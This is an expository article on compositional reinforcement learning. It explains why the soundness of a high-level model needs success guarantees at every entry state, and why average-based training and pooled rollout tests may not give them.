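# Uniform and average-case guarantees for subtasks in compositional reinforcement learning

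## What can a subtask guarantee promise about where the subtask begins?

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program, called an agent, to act through trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action, sees what follows, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward, a number that the designer attaches to good outcomes. These methods work poorly when a task is long and the reward comes only at the end. *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that earns its reward by leaving a building. A robot that wanders at random will hardly ever find the exit, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

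Compositional reinforcement learning divides a long task into parts. The designer trains and tests a separate controller for each part, then runs the controllers one after another. Much of the appeal, as with modular design elsewhere in engineering, is that a team can build and check components separately and then draw conclusions about the whole system. But a learned controller's test result depends on where the controller started, and a figure such as "95 percent success" may hold for any starting point or only for a typical one.

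### A building crossed room by room

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition probability for every combination of state, action and next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. For a robot indoors, the state might be its position and heading. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) models a robot in a grid labyrinth as an MDP with 1,600 states. The robot can turn left, turn right or move forward, but the floor is slippery, so each action has a 10 percent chance of producing the effect of one of the others. Some rooms contain lava, which ends the attempt, and the robot has to reach the goal with a probability of at least 0.95.

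A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state. In this field it is usually a neural network, and its choice may be random. In one rollout, a tester puts the robot in some state, runs the policy and records whether it succeeded. Two rollouts from the same state can end differently, for example if the robot slips in only one of them.

Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that an MDP is a simplification because it assumes the agent's observations reveal the full state. A robot with a camera, for example, sees only what is in front of it. Neary and colleagues also treat this case of partial observation, and they define the success of a subtask there just as they do for a robot that knows its exact position, so the question of starting states remains.

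A subtask is one part of the task together with its own policy. Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, specify it by four things:

- an entry set I, the states from which the subtask may begin;
- an exit set F, the states in which it counts as complete;
- a time limit T, the number of steps the robot has;
- a policy π, which controls the robot in the meantime.

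For a single room, the set I might contain the states just inside the door where the robot enters, and F the states at the far door. The subtask succeeds if the robot reaches any state in F within T steps. Otherwise it fails, and the whole run stops.

The subtask adapts an older construction, the option, which researchers in hierarchical reinforcement learning have used since 1999. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) defines an option as an initiation set (which corresponds to the entry set), a policy, and a probability of stopping in each state. The subtask replaces the stopping probabilities with a fixed exit set and a clock. A state can therefore be a bad place to begin even if the robot would eventually get through the room from there, because the clock may run out first.

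Neary and colleagues also require each exit set to lie either wholly inside a given entry set or wholly outside it. If the first room's exit set lies inside the second room's entry set, a robot that crosses the first room successfully can begin the second subtask from whichever exit state it reaches. This condition does not indicate how well the second policy performs from there.

A high-level model is a small MDP whose actions are whole subtasks, each of which succeeds with a single fixed probability and otherwise fails. Designers use it to choose a route through the building and to predict, before the robot attempts the whole task, how often it will succeed.

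### Success as a function of the starting state

For a given subtask, let σ(s) be the probability that the robot reaches the exit set within the time limit when it begins in entry state s and follows the subtask's policy:

σ(s) = P(the robot reaches F within T steps | it starts in s and follows π).

The success function gives the probability of completing the subtask from each starting state. A tester can estimate its value at one state by running many rollouts from that state and calculating the fraction that succeed.

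The success function is a special case of a policy's value at a starting state, which Murphy defines as the expected sum of the rewards that the agent collects from there. Suppose the reward is 1 when the robot first reaches the exit set and 0 at every other step. The sum is then 1 for a successful rollout and 0 for a failed one, so its expectation is σ(s). Neary and colleagues use this reward in their grid labyrinth.

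σ need not be the same at every state in the entry set. One entry state may be farther from the exit than another, or closer to the lava, or may have come up too rarely in training for the policy to learn what to do there. In Neary and colleagues' second version of the labyrinth, a ball rolls through the rooms under simulated physics. An entry set there contains every position within half a metre of a chosen point, combined with every velocity of up to half a metre per second. The same entry set can therefore include a ball at rest and a ball already rolling towards the lava, and one policy is unlikely to handle both equally well. Neary and colleagues had already noted in 2021 that success can vary with the entry state, while the high-level model holds only one number per subtask.

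The Markov property makes σ useful because, if the policy looks only at the current state and the clock restarts when the robot enters the room, the robot's earlier path affects its chances only through the entry state s. An earlier room can therefore make a later one easier or harder only by changing where the robot comes in.

### Every entry state, or an average over them

The requirement "the robot crosses this room with probability at least 0.95 when it begins in the entry set" can be read in two ways, because it doesn't specify which state in the entry set the robot begins in. *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains the high-level model's number for a subtask in much the same way, as the probability of completing the subtask from a state within its entry set.

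On the stricter reading, the probability has to be high enough wherever in the entry set the robot begins. This is a uniform guarantee:

σ(s) ≥ p for every s in I.

The uniform guarantee is equivalent to requiring that the worst-case success σ_min be at least p, where σ_min is the infimum of σ over the entry set, meaning the greatest number that σ never falls below. When the entry set is finite, the infimum is the smallest value of σ. The more general term is needed for cases like the rolling ball, which has infinitely many entry states, because σ may then have no smallest value.

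On the weaker reading, the probability has to be high enough on average. An average needs weights, and the weights come from a start distribution D, which gives each entry state s a probability D(s) of being the one drawn. An average-case guarantee is the condition

Σ D(s) σ(s) ≥ p, where the sum runs over all s in I,

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous entry sets. The left side is the chance of success for someone who first draws an entry state from D and then runs the policy once.

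A uniform guarantee implies the average-case one for every possible D, because an average cannot be lower than the smallest value being averaged. An average-case guarantee for a typical D does not imply the uniform one. The uniform guarantee follows only if the average meets the requirement under every start distribution, including those that put all their weight on a single state. Unlike a uniform guarantee, an average-case guarantee is therefore incomplete without a specified D.

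Even with a uniform guarantee of p = 0.95, the robot may fail one time in twenty from any entry state because it slips on the floor. The guarantee holds for every starting state, not just on average across them, but it still averages over everything random that happens afterwards.

Two published high-level models treat entry states differently. Neary and colleagues require the inequality to hold for every entry state, and their proof that the high-level model never overstates the true success probability depends on this requirement. Delgrange and colleagues instead set a room's success probability to an expected value over the states in which the robot enters, discounted so that slower crossings count for less. The distribution of those entry states depends on which door the robot came through.

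"Uniform" has two meanings here. A uniform guarantee covers every entry state, while sampling uniformly means drawing entry states with equal probability, which produces an equal-weight average success rate. Neary and colleagues state the requirement for every entry state, but in the grid labyrinth they estimate each policy's success from 300 rollouts, sampling the starting states uniformly from the entry set. More of these rollouts would bring the overall success rate closer to the equal-weight average of σ, but not to σ_min unless the two are equal.

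### A room with 100 entry states

The two readings can differ widely. In a hypothetical room, the entry set has 100 states and the required success probability is p = 0.95. The policy crosses the room with probability 0.99 from 95 of these states, but with probability only 0.20 from the other 5, where the robot stands in a corner beside the door.

With equal weights, the average success is

(95 × 0.99 + 5 × 0.20) / 100 = (94.05 + 1.00) / 100 = 0.9505,

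which meets the requirement. The worst case is σ_min = 0.20, which misses it by 0.75. The same policy in the same room therefore has an average-case guarantee of 0.95 under equal weights and is nowhere near a uniform guarantee of 0.95.

A tester who looks only at the total success rate will not notice that the policy usually fails from the corners. Of 300 rollouts with equally likely starting states, about 15 begin in a corner, and about 12 of those fail. About 3 of the other 285 or so also fail, which leaves roughly 285 successes out of 300, or 95 percent. A second policy that succeeded with probability 0.9505 from each of the 100 states would have about the same total, but it would satisfy the uniform guarantee.

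The average also depends on how the starting states are weighted. If the corner states have total probability q and the subtask otherwise starts in one of the 95 good states, the average success rate is 0.99 − 0.79q.

| Start distribution | Probability of a corner, q | Average success | Meets 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corners | 0 | 0.99 | Yes |
| Equal weights | 0.05 | 0.9505 | Yes |
| Corners half the time | 0.50 | 0.595 | No |
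| Corners only | 1 | 0.20 | No |

The requirement fails once q exceeds about 0.0506, so equal weights pass with almost nothing to spare.

### The states a tester chooses and the states a robot arrives in

Whoever trains or tests the policy chooses the start distribution D. In training, D is part of the objective. *Contrastive Initial State Buffer for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) formulates the standard goal as maximizing expected reward over starting states drawn from a given distribution. A tester with a simulator can weight all starting states equally, leave out the corners, or begin every rollout in the middle of the doorway.

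When the whole system runs, the robot enters the second room wherever the first policy left it, not at a state drawn from D. The arrival distribution ν is the distribution of these entry states over only the runs in which the earlier subtasks succeeded. It depends on the earlier policies, the high-level plan's route through the building, and the randomness of the floor.

In the example of the room with 100 entry states, suppose that the policy for the room before it always brings the robot through the middle of the door. Then ν gives the corners no weight, and the robot crosses the second room 99 percent of the time. Now an engineer retrains the first policy, and it learns to stay close to the wall, which is quicker. The robot gets through the first room more reliably, but half of its arrivals are in a corner of the second, so it crosses the second room only 59.5 percent of the time. The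 second policy hasn't changed, and neither has its σ or its test result of 0.9505 under equal weights.

Delgrange and colleagues meet this problem in their own method, which trains a policy for each room separately, from a starting distribution that the designer picks. Once a planner joins the rooms together, the states in which the agent enters a room depend on the planner's choices and on the policies in the other rooms. They call the resulting change an initial distribution shift. Their experiments also show that a designer can spread the agent's starting positions evenly and still miss part of the state. They gave every possible entry position equal weight in training, but the rooms also contain adversaries that move from one room to another, and the adversaries' positions when the agent enters may be distributed quite differently than in training.

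The shift affects learning as well as measurement. In *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021) study an agent that crosses a nine-room building by way of intermediate goals. They warn that a policy trained from the wrong distribution of starting states can perform poorly when the agent uses it during the full journey. Their algorithm therefore trains the policy for each leg only after it has policies for the earlier legs, and takes the starting states from where those policies arrive. The problem also affects language models. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish the contexts in which a model practises a single skill from those it meets partway through a longer problem.

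A uniform guarantee holds for any ν, as long as the robot arrives in the entry set. An average-case guarantee under D applies to the running system when ν equals D. When the two differ, the success rate of 0.9505 measured in the test could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.99 in the running system.

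## Why does the high-level model need success from every entry state?

The requirement of success from every entry state comes from a theorem that states when the high-level model's prediction for the whole task is never too high. A prediction that is too low is acceptable for safety purposes. Neary and colleagues presented their framework at the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling in 2022 and extended it to partial observation the following year.

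Engineers chained controllers together long before they began learning controllers from data. In *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors* (1999), Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek describe a robot that bats a thrown ball around an obstacle with a flat paddle and brings it to rest at a chosen spot. No single controller could handle every position and velocity of the ball, so they used several. They compare each controller to a funnel because it steers the ball from any state in a certain region to a goal of its own. Working backwards from the final goal, they placed each controller's goal inside the next controller's region.

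Without noise, each of these controllers succeeds from every state in its region, so the success function σ equals 1 throughout the region and it doesn't matter where the ball arrives. Neary and colleagues kept the idea of fitting each goal inside the next region, but required a minimum probability of success instead of certainty.

### Subtasks that fit together

Neary and colleagues call subtasks composable if they meet the condition that no exit set lies partly inside an entry set and partly outside it. In symbols, for every pair of subtasks i and j:

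F_i ⊆ I_j or F_i ∩ I_j = ∅.

Composability rules out cases where completing one subtask doesn't determine whether the next can begin. Suppose a robot has one subtask for crossing a hall and another for crossing the kitchen beyond it. If the hall's exit set covers the full width of the doorway but the kitchen's entry set covers only the left half, a robot that crosses the hall may or may not be allowed to start the kitchen subtask. If a planner's only information is that the robot has crossed the hall, it can't determine which case holds.

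The next step is to group the states of the environment. Two states belong to the same group if exactly the same subtasks may begin in both, and both or neither lie in the final target set. Each group becomes one state of the high-level model. All states outside the target set and outside every entry set go into a single failure state.

Composability, together with a similar assumption about the target set, puts the whole exit set of a subtask into one group. Completing a subtask therefore leads to the same high-level state, whichever exit state the robot reaches. In the grid labyrinth, this grouping reduces 1,600 environment states to a dozen high-level states connected by twelve subtasks. A robot halfway across a room is usually in a state that belongs to the failure group, even on a successful run. This causes no trouble because the high-level model describes the robot only when one subtask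 ends and another begins.

### One probability for each subtask

The high-level model has a single success probability p_c for each subtask c. If the planner chooses c, the model moves to the next high-level state with probability p_c and to the failure state otherwise. A meta-policy μ chooses a subtask in each high-level state, possibly at random, and so determines the route through the building.

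The number p_c can be an estimate for an existing policy or a requirement for one still in training. An optimization procedure chooses the required values. In both cases, p_c is the same for every entry state, even when the true probability of success varies. Neary and colleagues accept this inaccuracy because such a simple model makes planning and verification tractable.

The difficulty of a subtask can vary widely between entry states, even within a small region. *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur, 2020) gives the example of a robot that drives through a maze of rooms and cannot reverse. Each doorway is a single state in the high-level model. A robot facing the next room can drive straight in, but the same transition is much harder if it faces the other way. A robot near the edge of the doorway is also more likely to hit the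 wall than one in the middle. Defining a separate region for each heading would require infinitely many regions, because headings are continuous.

Jothimurugan and colleagues conclude that a high-level model of this kind is a true MDP only if each transition has exactly the same probability from every state in the region. Otherwise the probability of the next transition depends on information that the high-level state leaves out. They therefore record the infimum and supremum of each transition probability over the region and plan conservatively with the infimum. The framework that Neary and colleagues published a year later keeps one number, which only has to be a lower bound.

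### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of Neary and colleagues applies to any composable collection of subtasks and any meta-policy μ. Suppose that, for every subtask c and every entry state s in its entry set,

σ_c(s) ≥ p_c.

Then

P_real(μ) ≥ P_model(μ),

where P_real(μ) is the probability that the real system reaches the target set under μ, and P_model(μ) is the probability that the high-level model reaches its goal state. In other words, the high-level model is sound: its prediction never exceeds the true success probability. If a planner finds a route with a predicted success of 0.95, the robot will reach the target at least 95 percent of the time.

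Neary and colleagues prove this by comparing paths. A path through the high-level model is a sequence G₀, c₀, G₁, c₁, …, G_m, in which each G is a high-level state, each c is the subtask chosen there, and G_m is the goal. The probability of such a path is a product with one pair of factors per subtask:

μ(G₀, c₀) p_{c₀} × μ(G₁, c₁) p_{c₁} × … × μ(G_{m−1}, c_{m−1}) p_{c_{m−1}}.

Here μ(G, c) is the probability that the meta-policy chooses c in G. Adding these products over all paths that reach the goal gives P_model(μ). If the meta-policy never randomizes, only one path can reach the goal, and the prediction is the product of the p_c values along that path. In the grid labyrinth, the final plan used five subtasks, each with a required success probability of about 0.99, and 0.99⁵ is about 0.951, just over the 0.95 required for the whole task.

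The proof then matches each high-level path to a set of real runs. A real run lists the robot's state, active subtask and action at every time step. It matches a high-level path if the robot carries out the same subtasks in the same order, is in the right group of states at each handover, and completes every subtask within its time limit. Since a run lists its subtasks, it can match only one high-level path to the goal, so the sets are disjoint and the proof can add up their probabilities. Every run in these sets ends in the target set.

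It remains to show that each set of runs is at least as probable as its high-level path. This is Lemma 1, and the proof goes by induction along the path, one subtask at a time. At the start there is nothing to compare, since the robot is certain to be in its initial state and the model is certain to be in the corresponding high-level state. Now suppose the inequality holds up to G_l, where the meta-policy chooses subtask c. The probability that the real run continues to match the path through the next subtask is at least

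(probability of matching up to G_l) × μ(G_l, c) × Σ α(s) σ_c(s),

where the sum runs over the states s in G_l. The weight α(s) is the probability that the robot is in state s at this handover, given that it has followed the path so far. The corresponding step in the high-level model multiplies by μ(G_l, c) × p_c. The induction therefore needs

Σ α(s) σ_c(s) ≥ p_c.

The proof uses "for every entry state" at this point. If σ_c(s) ≥ p_c for every s, then replacing each σ_c(s) in the sum with p_c cannot increase the sum. Because the weights add up to 1, the new sum equals p_c. The original sum is therefore at least p_c, whatever the weights are.

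The proof describes α only as "some distribution" over the states in the group. More specifically, α is the distribution of arrival states for runs that have followed one particular high-level path. Calculating it would mean analysing the whole system at once, which the framework is meant to avoid. A lower bound on the probability of success from every entry state holds for any α, so α doesn't need to be known.

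The calculation also relies on two less obvious features of the framework. The meta-policy depends only on the high-level state, so μ(G_l, c) is the same for every s in the group and can be taken outside the sum. In the 2023 version, where a policy may use past observations, its memory is reset at each handover. If the kitchen policy kept observations from the hall, its chance of success would depend on more than the entry state, and σ_c(s) would no longer describe it.

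The last step is to add the inequalities over all high-level paths that reach the goal. The sum on the model's side is P_model(μ). The sum on the real side is at most P_real(μ), because all the matching runs reach the target and no run appears twice.

### Two subtasks and a mean

In the hall and kitchen example, with made-up numbers, the robot always starts the hall in the same state and crosses it with probability 0.9. It can enter the kitchen on the left or right of the doorway. The kitchen policy succeeds with probability σ(left) = 1 from the left and σ(right) = 0.6 from the right.

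A tester who starts half the kitchen rollouts on each side will find a mean of 0.8. Suppose the designer enters this mean into the high-level model as the kitchen's p_c. The model then predicts 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the whole task. The true success rate depends on where the hall policy brings the robot:

| Side on which the robot leaves the hall | True success | Prediction from the mean | Prediction from the minimum |
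|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Left and right equally often | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Always right | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

When the robot always arrives on the right, all the weight in α is on the right, and Σ α(s) σ(s) is 0.6. The induction requires at least 0.8 here, so it fails, and the prediction exceeds the true success rate. If p_c is instead set to the minimum, 0.6, the prediction is sound in all three rows.

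More rollouts would not correct the error, since both numbers in the model are already exact. The designer lacks a fact about the two policies together, namely which successful runs of the hall end on which side. The high-level model cannot represent this fact, because completing the hall always leads to the same high-level state.

### Training, reordering and reuse

The condition is strict, but it lets the designer treat each subtask as a separate component. Whether σ_c(s) ≥ p_c holds depends only on the subtask's own policy, its entry and exit sets, its time limit and the dynamics during the subtask. A team can therefore train the kitchen policy before a hall policy exists. If the team later replaces the hall policy with a better one, the kitchen's bound p_c still holds, even if the robot now arrives on the other side of the doorway.

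The condition also lets the planner choose a route after testing. With uniform guarantees, the same p_c values are valid for every route, so the planner can use them to compare routes. Averages over the arrivals on one route would not necessarily apply to another. In the grid labyrinth, the planner first chose a short route past the lava, then switched to the longer route with five subtasks when the policy for one lava room reached a success probability of only 0.88, below the required 0.97.

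Neary and colleagues took this furthest in their rolling-ball experiment. They built four labyrinths by rearranging the same six rooms, and required the ball to reach its goal with probability at least 0.95 in each. In the first labyrinth, they trained policies for three subtasks, using 150,000 steps in total. In the second, the planner found a route that reused two of these policies and needed one new one. By the fourth, every policy on the chosen route already existed, and the algorithm used the high-level model to predict that the route would meet the requirement without taking any steps in the new labyrinth.

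Several design choices made the transfer possible. Each policy observed the ball's position relative to the entry point of its own subtask, so its observations didn't depend on where the room was in the labyrinth. The exit sets limited the ball's speed as well as its position, so a ball that went through a doorway too fast had not completed its subtask. However, the reused p_c values were estimates from sampled rollouts, and the theorem's guarantee applies only if those estimates are lower bounds at every entry state.

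The argument fails if the change is inside the room, since σ itself may change. Jothimurugan and colleagues tested such a case by putting an obstacle in the middle room of a nine-room maze. They kept all the trained policies, including one that now drove the robot into the obstacle, but took new samples in the altered maze to re-estimate the worst-case transition probabilities. The planner then found a way around. Re-estimating took far fewer samples than training new policies would have.

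*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) extends the idea to teams of different kinds of robots. A contract specifies a subtask, a time limit, a required success probability and rules for coordinating with the rest of the team, but not which robot does the work. Any robot whose policy satisfies the contract can replace another without changes to the other robots' policies. In one of the paper's test environments, a rook, a king and a knight press plates that open gates so that the king can reach a throne.

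The entry set for a stage of the task is the union of the goal sets of all the steps that lead to it, plus the initial state if the task begins there. The stage's policy must learn to succeed from any state in that set. For example, the knight's policy for pressing the blue plate has to find a path from any position the knight might occupy while the blue gate is still closed.

The every-state condition is necessary for this kind of reuse. Suppose σ_c(s) is below p_c at a single entry state s. For a new task that begins in s and consists of subtask c alone, the high-level model would predict a success probability of p_c, but the true probability would be only σ_c(s). So for one number to be sound in every task that may use the subtask, σ must be at least that number at every entry state. The largest such number is σ_min.

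### Sufficient, but not necessary for a given system

In a given system, the theorem's conclusion can hold even when its condition fails. In the example of the hall and the kitchen, σ(right) = 0.6 is below the assumed 0.8, but if the robot always arrives on the left, the true success rate is 0.90 and the prediction of 0.72 is safe. The induction only requires Σ α(s) σ_c(s) ≥ p_c for the arrival distributions that occur. States the robot never enters have zero weight in these sums, so poor performance there doesn't matter.

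The high-level model of Delgrange and colleagues uses a room's average success and does not require success from every entry state. They assume that the entry distribution for each door stays the same regardless of which exit state the robot reached in the previous room or which policy brought it there. The weights α are therefore part of the problem's description, and multiplying the averages along a route gives the exact discounted value. The prediction remains sound even if a policy fails completely from some entry state, because the average includes those failures.

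In exchange, the planner needs more memory. Delgrange and colleagues give an example of a room in which the right exit depends on the door by which the robot entered, because some combinations of entrance and exit lead it into a bad state. Their high-level states are therefore pairs of the current and previous rooms. The approach also depends on the assumption about entry distributions. In the kitchen example, this assumption would mean that how often the robot arrives on the left doesn't depend on the hall policy.

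When the every-state condition does hold, the prediction may be far too low. If the robot nearly always arrives on the left, a model that uses the minimum predicts a 54 percent chance of success for a task that succeeds almost 90 percent of the time. The planner may then reject a good route or require more training for a policy that already works. Jothimurugan and colleagues acknowledge the same drawback in their conservative planner. They prove a bound on how much worse its plan can be than the best plan using the same policies. The bound shrinks to zero as the best and worst transition probabilities and rewards within each region approach each other.

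This result suggests making entry sets small, so that σ can vary only a little. In their maze experiments, Jothimurugan and colleagues compared regions that covered only the doorways with regions that covered entire rooms. The doorway regions gave the highest reward, and the whole-room regions did poorly. These runs used a second, more practical algorithm that plans with averages, so they support small regions in general but do not test the conservative bound.

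Under composability, however, shrinking one subtask's entry set also shrinks the exit set of the subtask before it. Suppose the designer removes the right side of the doorway from the kitchen's entry set. The kitchen's worst-case success probability rises from 0.6 to 1. But the hall's exit set must now exclude the right side too, so a robot that ends up there has not completed the hall. If the hall policy can learn to bring the robot to the left side with probability 0.9, its previous success probability, the predicted success of the whole task rises from 0.54 to 0.90. If the policy still brings the robot to each side equally often, and the robot has no time left to move over, the hall's success probability and the predicted success of the whole task both drop to 0.45.

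## What do training and testing measure instead?

Theorem 1 requires a lower bound on the success function that holds at every entry state. Standard training methods maximize an average over starting states, and the usual test estimates such an average. Neary and colleagues use averages for both training and testing in their labyrinth experiments.

### The average in the training objective

*Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) gives the standard setup. Its MDP includes an initial state distribution d₀, the probability that a training run, or episode, begins in each state. If V(s) is the expected sum of discounted rewards that the policy π collects from state s, the objective is

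J(π) = Σ d₀(s) V(s).

If a subtask gives a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere, then without discounting, V(s) equals σ(s). The objective J is then Σ D(s) σ(s), the left side of the average-case guarantee. Policy gradient methods change the policy's parameters in small steps that increase J.

A region of the entry set with total probability q contributes at most q to this sum, so a policy that always fails from 1 percent of its starts loses at most 0.01. Training may make a bad region worse. In the room with 100 equally likely entry states, the policy succeeds with probability 0.99 from 95 of them and 0.20 from the five in the corner. Suppose an update raises the 0.99 to 1 and lowers the 0.20 to 0.05. The average rises from 0.9505 to 0.9525, so the update counts as an improvement, although the worst-case success probability falls by three quarters.

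This trade-off can be avoided if the policy can make a separate choice for every state (and, if there is a time limit, for every number of steps left). In an MDP, a single policy of this kind can be optimal from every state at once. If every entry state has some weight in D, such a policy that maximizes the average also maximizes σ at each entry state. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this "tabular" case with restricted classes of policies, which may not contain the optimal one. A neural network of limited size uses the same parameters in many states, so a change that helps in one state can hurt in another, and the weights in D determine which state matters more.

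Rare starting states can also slow learning in the tabular case. Agarwal and colleagues bound how many updates several methods need to get close to the best possible value. For two of them, the bound grows with the square of a mismatch coefficient, which is the largest ratio of the fraction of time an optimal policy spends in a state to that state's probability in the start distribution. If the state with the largest ratio were a tenth as likely to be the starting state, the bound would be 100 times as large. They also prove that first-order methods, which use only the gradient, cannot avoid this kind of dependence, even with exact gradients. The natural policy gradient does avoid it in the tabular case with exact gradients.

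Agarwal and colleagues prefer average-case guarantees because reinforcement learning borrows its approximation methods from supervised learning, where the available bounds usually apply to the expected error under a distribution, not the error on every possible input.

### One success rate from 300 rollouts

In the labyrinth experiments, Neary and colleagues start each training episode in a state drawn with equal probability from the subtask's entry set. They train one subtask at a time, in rounds of 50,000 steps, using proximal policy optimization, a common policy gradient method. They use a discount factor of 0.99, so even in the grid version the objective is not quite the average success probability. Reaching the exit after 30 steps counts as about 0.74 rather than 1, so success from entry states far from the exit gets less weight.

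After each round they run the policy 300 times from entry states drawn with equal probability, and record the fraction of successes, σ̂_c. They introduce σ̂_c as an estimate of the infimum, σ_min, but they pool all 300 outcomes and never take a minimum.

The algorithm then uses σ̂_c in place of the infimum throughout. An optimization routine sets the required probability p_c for each subtask, never below the subtask's current σ̂_c. A simple rule is to next train the subtask whose σ̂_c is furthest below its p_c. Once a subtask has trained for its maximum of 500,000 steps, σ̂_c also becomes an upper limit on its p_c, because the planner assumes the policy will not improve further. After every round, the planner uses the current estimates in the high-level model to find the best route. Training ends when the predicted success probability of that route exceeds 0.95.

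This stopping rule adds a small error of its own. For a policy with a true average of 0.99, the standard error of a success rate from 300 rollouts is about 0.006, and for a product of five such rates it is about 0.012. The algorithm checks the prediction after every round and stops the first time it is high enough, so a few lucky rollouts can end training too early. More rollouts would reduce this error, but not the error from using an average where the theorem requires a minimum.

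### The lava room in three versions

In the grid labyrinth, subtask 4 crosses one of the lava rooms. The planner changed its route because it estimated this subtask's success probability at 0.88, below the required 0.97. The short route through the lava rooms used four subtasks. If subtask 4 succeeded with probability 0.88, the whole route would succeed at most 88 percent of the time, even if the other three subtasks never failed.

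Neary and colleagues repeated the grid experiment with ten random seeds. In some runs, the policy for subtask 4 learned to pass the lava about 80 percent of the time, and in others it never learned to pass it within its budget. All ten runs met the overall requirement by 1.4 million training steps, because the planner eventually stopped using that room.

In another version, the policy isn't given the robot's position and receives only a 140-by-140-pixel picture of the robot's immediate surroundings. Subtask 4 had a higher estimated success rate in this version, 0.94, and the high-level model predicted a success probability of 0.91 for the lava route. The other three subtasks together must therefore have had an estimated success rate of about 0.97. The predicted 0.91 was still below the required 0.95, and the planner again chose the longer route.

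The continuous version, with the rolling ball, has the same layout and led to the same change of route. Its training objective differs more from the success probability. At every step the ball receives a penalty proportional to its distance from the exit, and Neary and colleagues add a penalty for touching lava so that the policy does not learn to end the episode early by rolling into it. The test still uses the pooled success rate. Each entry state has two coordinates for position and two for velocity, so 300 starting states cover the entry set about as densely as a grid with four values per coordinate. By these estimates, the system met the requirement after 450,000 training steps. A single policy for the whole labyrinth had not met it after more than 13 million steps, but Neary and colleagues acknowledge that this policy lacked the information contained in the entry and exit sets.

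The pooled rate was good evidence for rejecting the lava room. If the average is below p_c, σ_min must be too, and the estimate of 0.88, with a standard error of about 0.02, is well below 0.97.

A test of 300 rollouts is much weaker evidence for accepting the subtasks on the final route, which needed success probabilities of about 0.99. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.99 from every entry state fails three times in 300 rollouts on average, and so does one that always fails from 1 percent of its entry states and always succeeds from the rest.

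Neary and colleagues concede that randomly sampled entry states provide "only rough estimates" of the lower bound, particularly in the continuous labyrinth, where each entry set is infinite. They argue that the estimates were still good enough for high-level decisions, because the algorithm used them effectively to choose which subtasks to train, and that better estimates could only improve its performance. The experiments support this argument for planning. But if σ varies over the entry set, its equal-weight average is above σ_min, so the estimates tend to be too high as well as rough, which is unsafe for verification.

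### Agreement on one route

Neary and colleagues also compared the high-level model's prediction with the whole system's measured success rate at regular intervals during training, and the two agreed closely. They first described this agreement as an empirical confirmation of Theorem 1. In 2023 they concluded that the predictions were accurate enough for planning and verifying routes.

The agreement shows that the average success in the tests was close to the average success over the states where the subtasks began on that route. It doesn't show that σ was high at every entry state. Suppose the policy that leads into the room with 100 entry states brings the robot into a corner on 5 percent of its arrivals. The robot then crosses the room with probability 0.9505, exactly as the pooled test predicts. If the robot never arrives in a corner, it crosses with probability 0.99 and the prediction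 is too low. In both cases, σ_min is 0.20.

If the model had used true minima and σ had varied much, the measured success rate would usually have been above the prediction. Close agreement could mean that σ hardly varied, which is plausible for small entry sets in a grid, or that the robot's arrivals resembled the test draws. Comparing two overall success rates cannot distinguish between these explanations.

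Measurements on other routes provide some further evidence. When Neary and colleagues moved policies from the first rolling-ball labyrinth to the second, the measured success rate again matched the prediction. Each new route tests one more arrival distribution, but entry states that the ball never reaches on any tested route don't affect these measurements.

### Hoeffding's inequality and the pooled rate

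Neary and colleagues note that the infimum cannot be known exactly in practice but can be estimated from rollouts. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed average is likely to be from the true one, cannot provide a margin of error for the infimum when rollouts are pooled, however many there are.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed mean of n independent outcomes between 0 and 1 exceeds their true mean by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²). With n = 300, this bound falls to 5 percent at ε ≈ 0.071. Even 300 successes in 300 rollouts would give a lower bound of only 0.929 at 95 percent confidence, and reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 15,000 rollouts. An exact binomial calculation is tighter at such high success rates, and gives a lower bound of about 0.990 for the same 300 successes.

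Both are bounds on the mean. In a pooled test, the starting state of each rollout is a random draw from D, so the rollout succeeds with probability

m = Σ D(s) σ(s).

The rollouts are independent, so the total number of successes has a binomial distribution that depends only on n and m. The policy that does worse in the corners and one that succeeds with probability 0.9505 from every entry state therefore have the same distribution of totals, and no statistical method can distinguish them using only the total. If all the rollouts began in one fixed state, Hoeffding's inequality would bound σ at that state. To bound σ_min, a tester needs such a bound at every entry state, or an assumption about how much σ can change between states.

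Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, study a more general form of this problem. They consider a large set of coins, each with its own unknown probability of heads and each tossed t times. They show that the results provide information only about the first t moments of these probabilities, which are the average of the probabilities, the average of their squares, and so on up to the power t. If entry states are the coins and rollouts are the tosses, one rollout per state provides information only about the mean of σ.

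Two rollouts per state would reveal more at the same cost. Suppose the tester draws 150 entry states and runs the policy twice from each. With the policy that struggles in the corners, the probability that both runs fail is

0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.80² ≈ 0.032,

so about five of the 150 pairs should be double failures. With the policy that has the same success probability everywhere, the figure is 0.0495² ≈ 0.0025, and most tests would contain no double failure.

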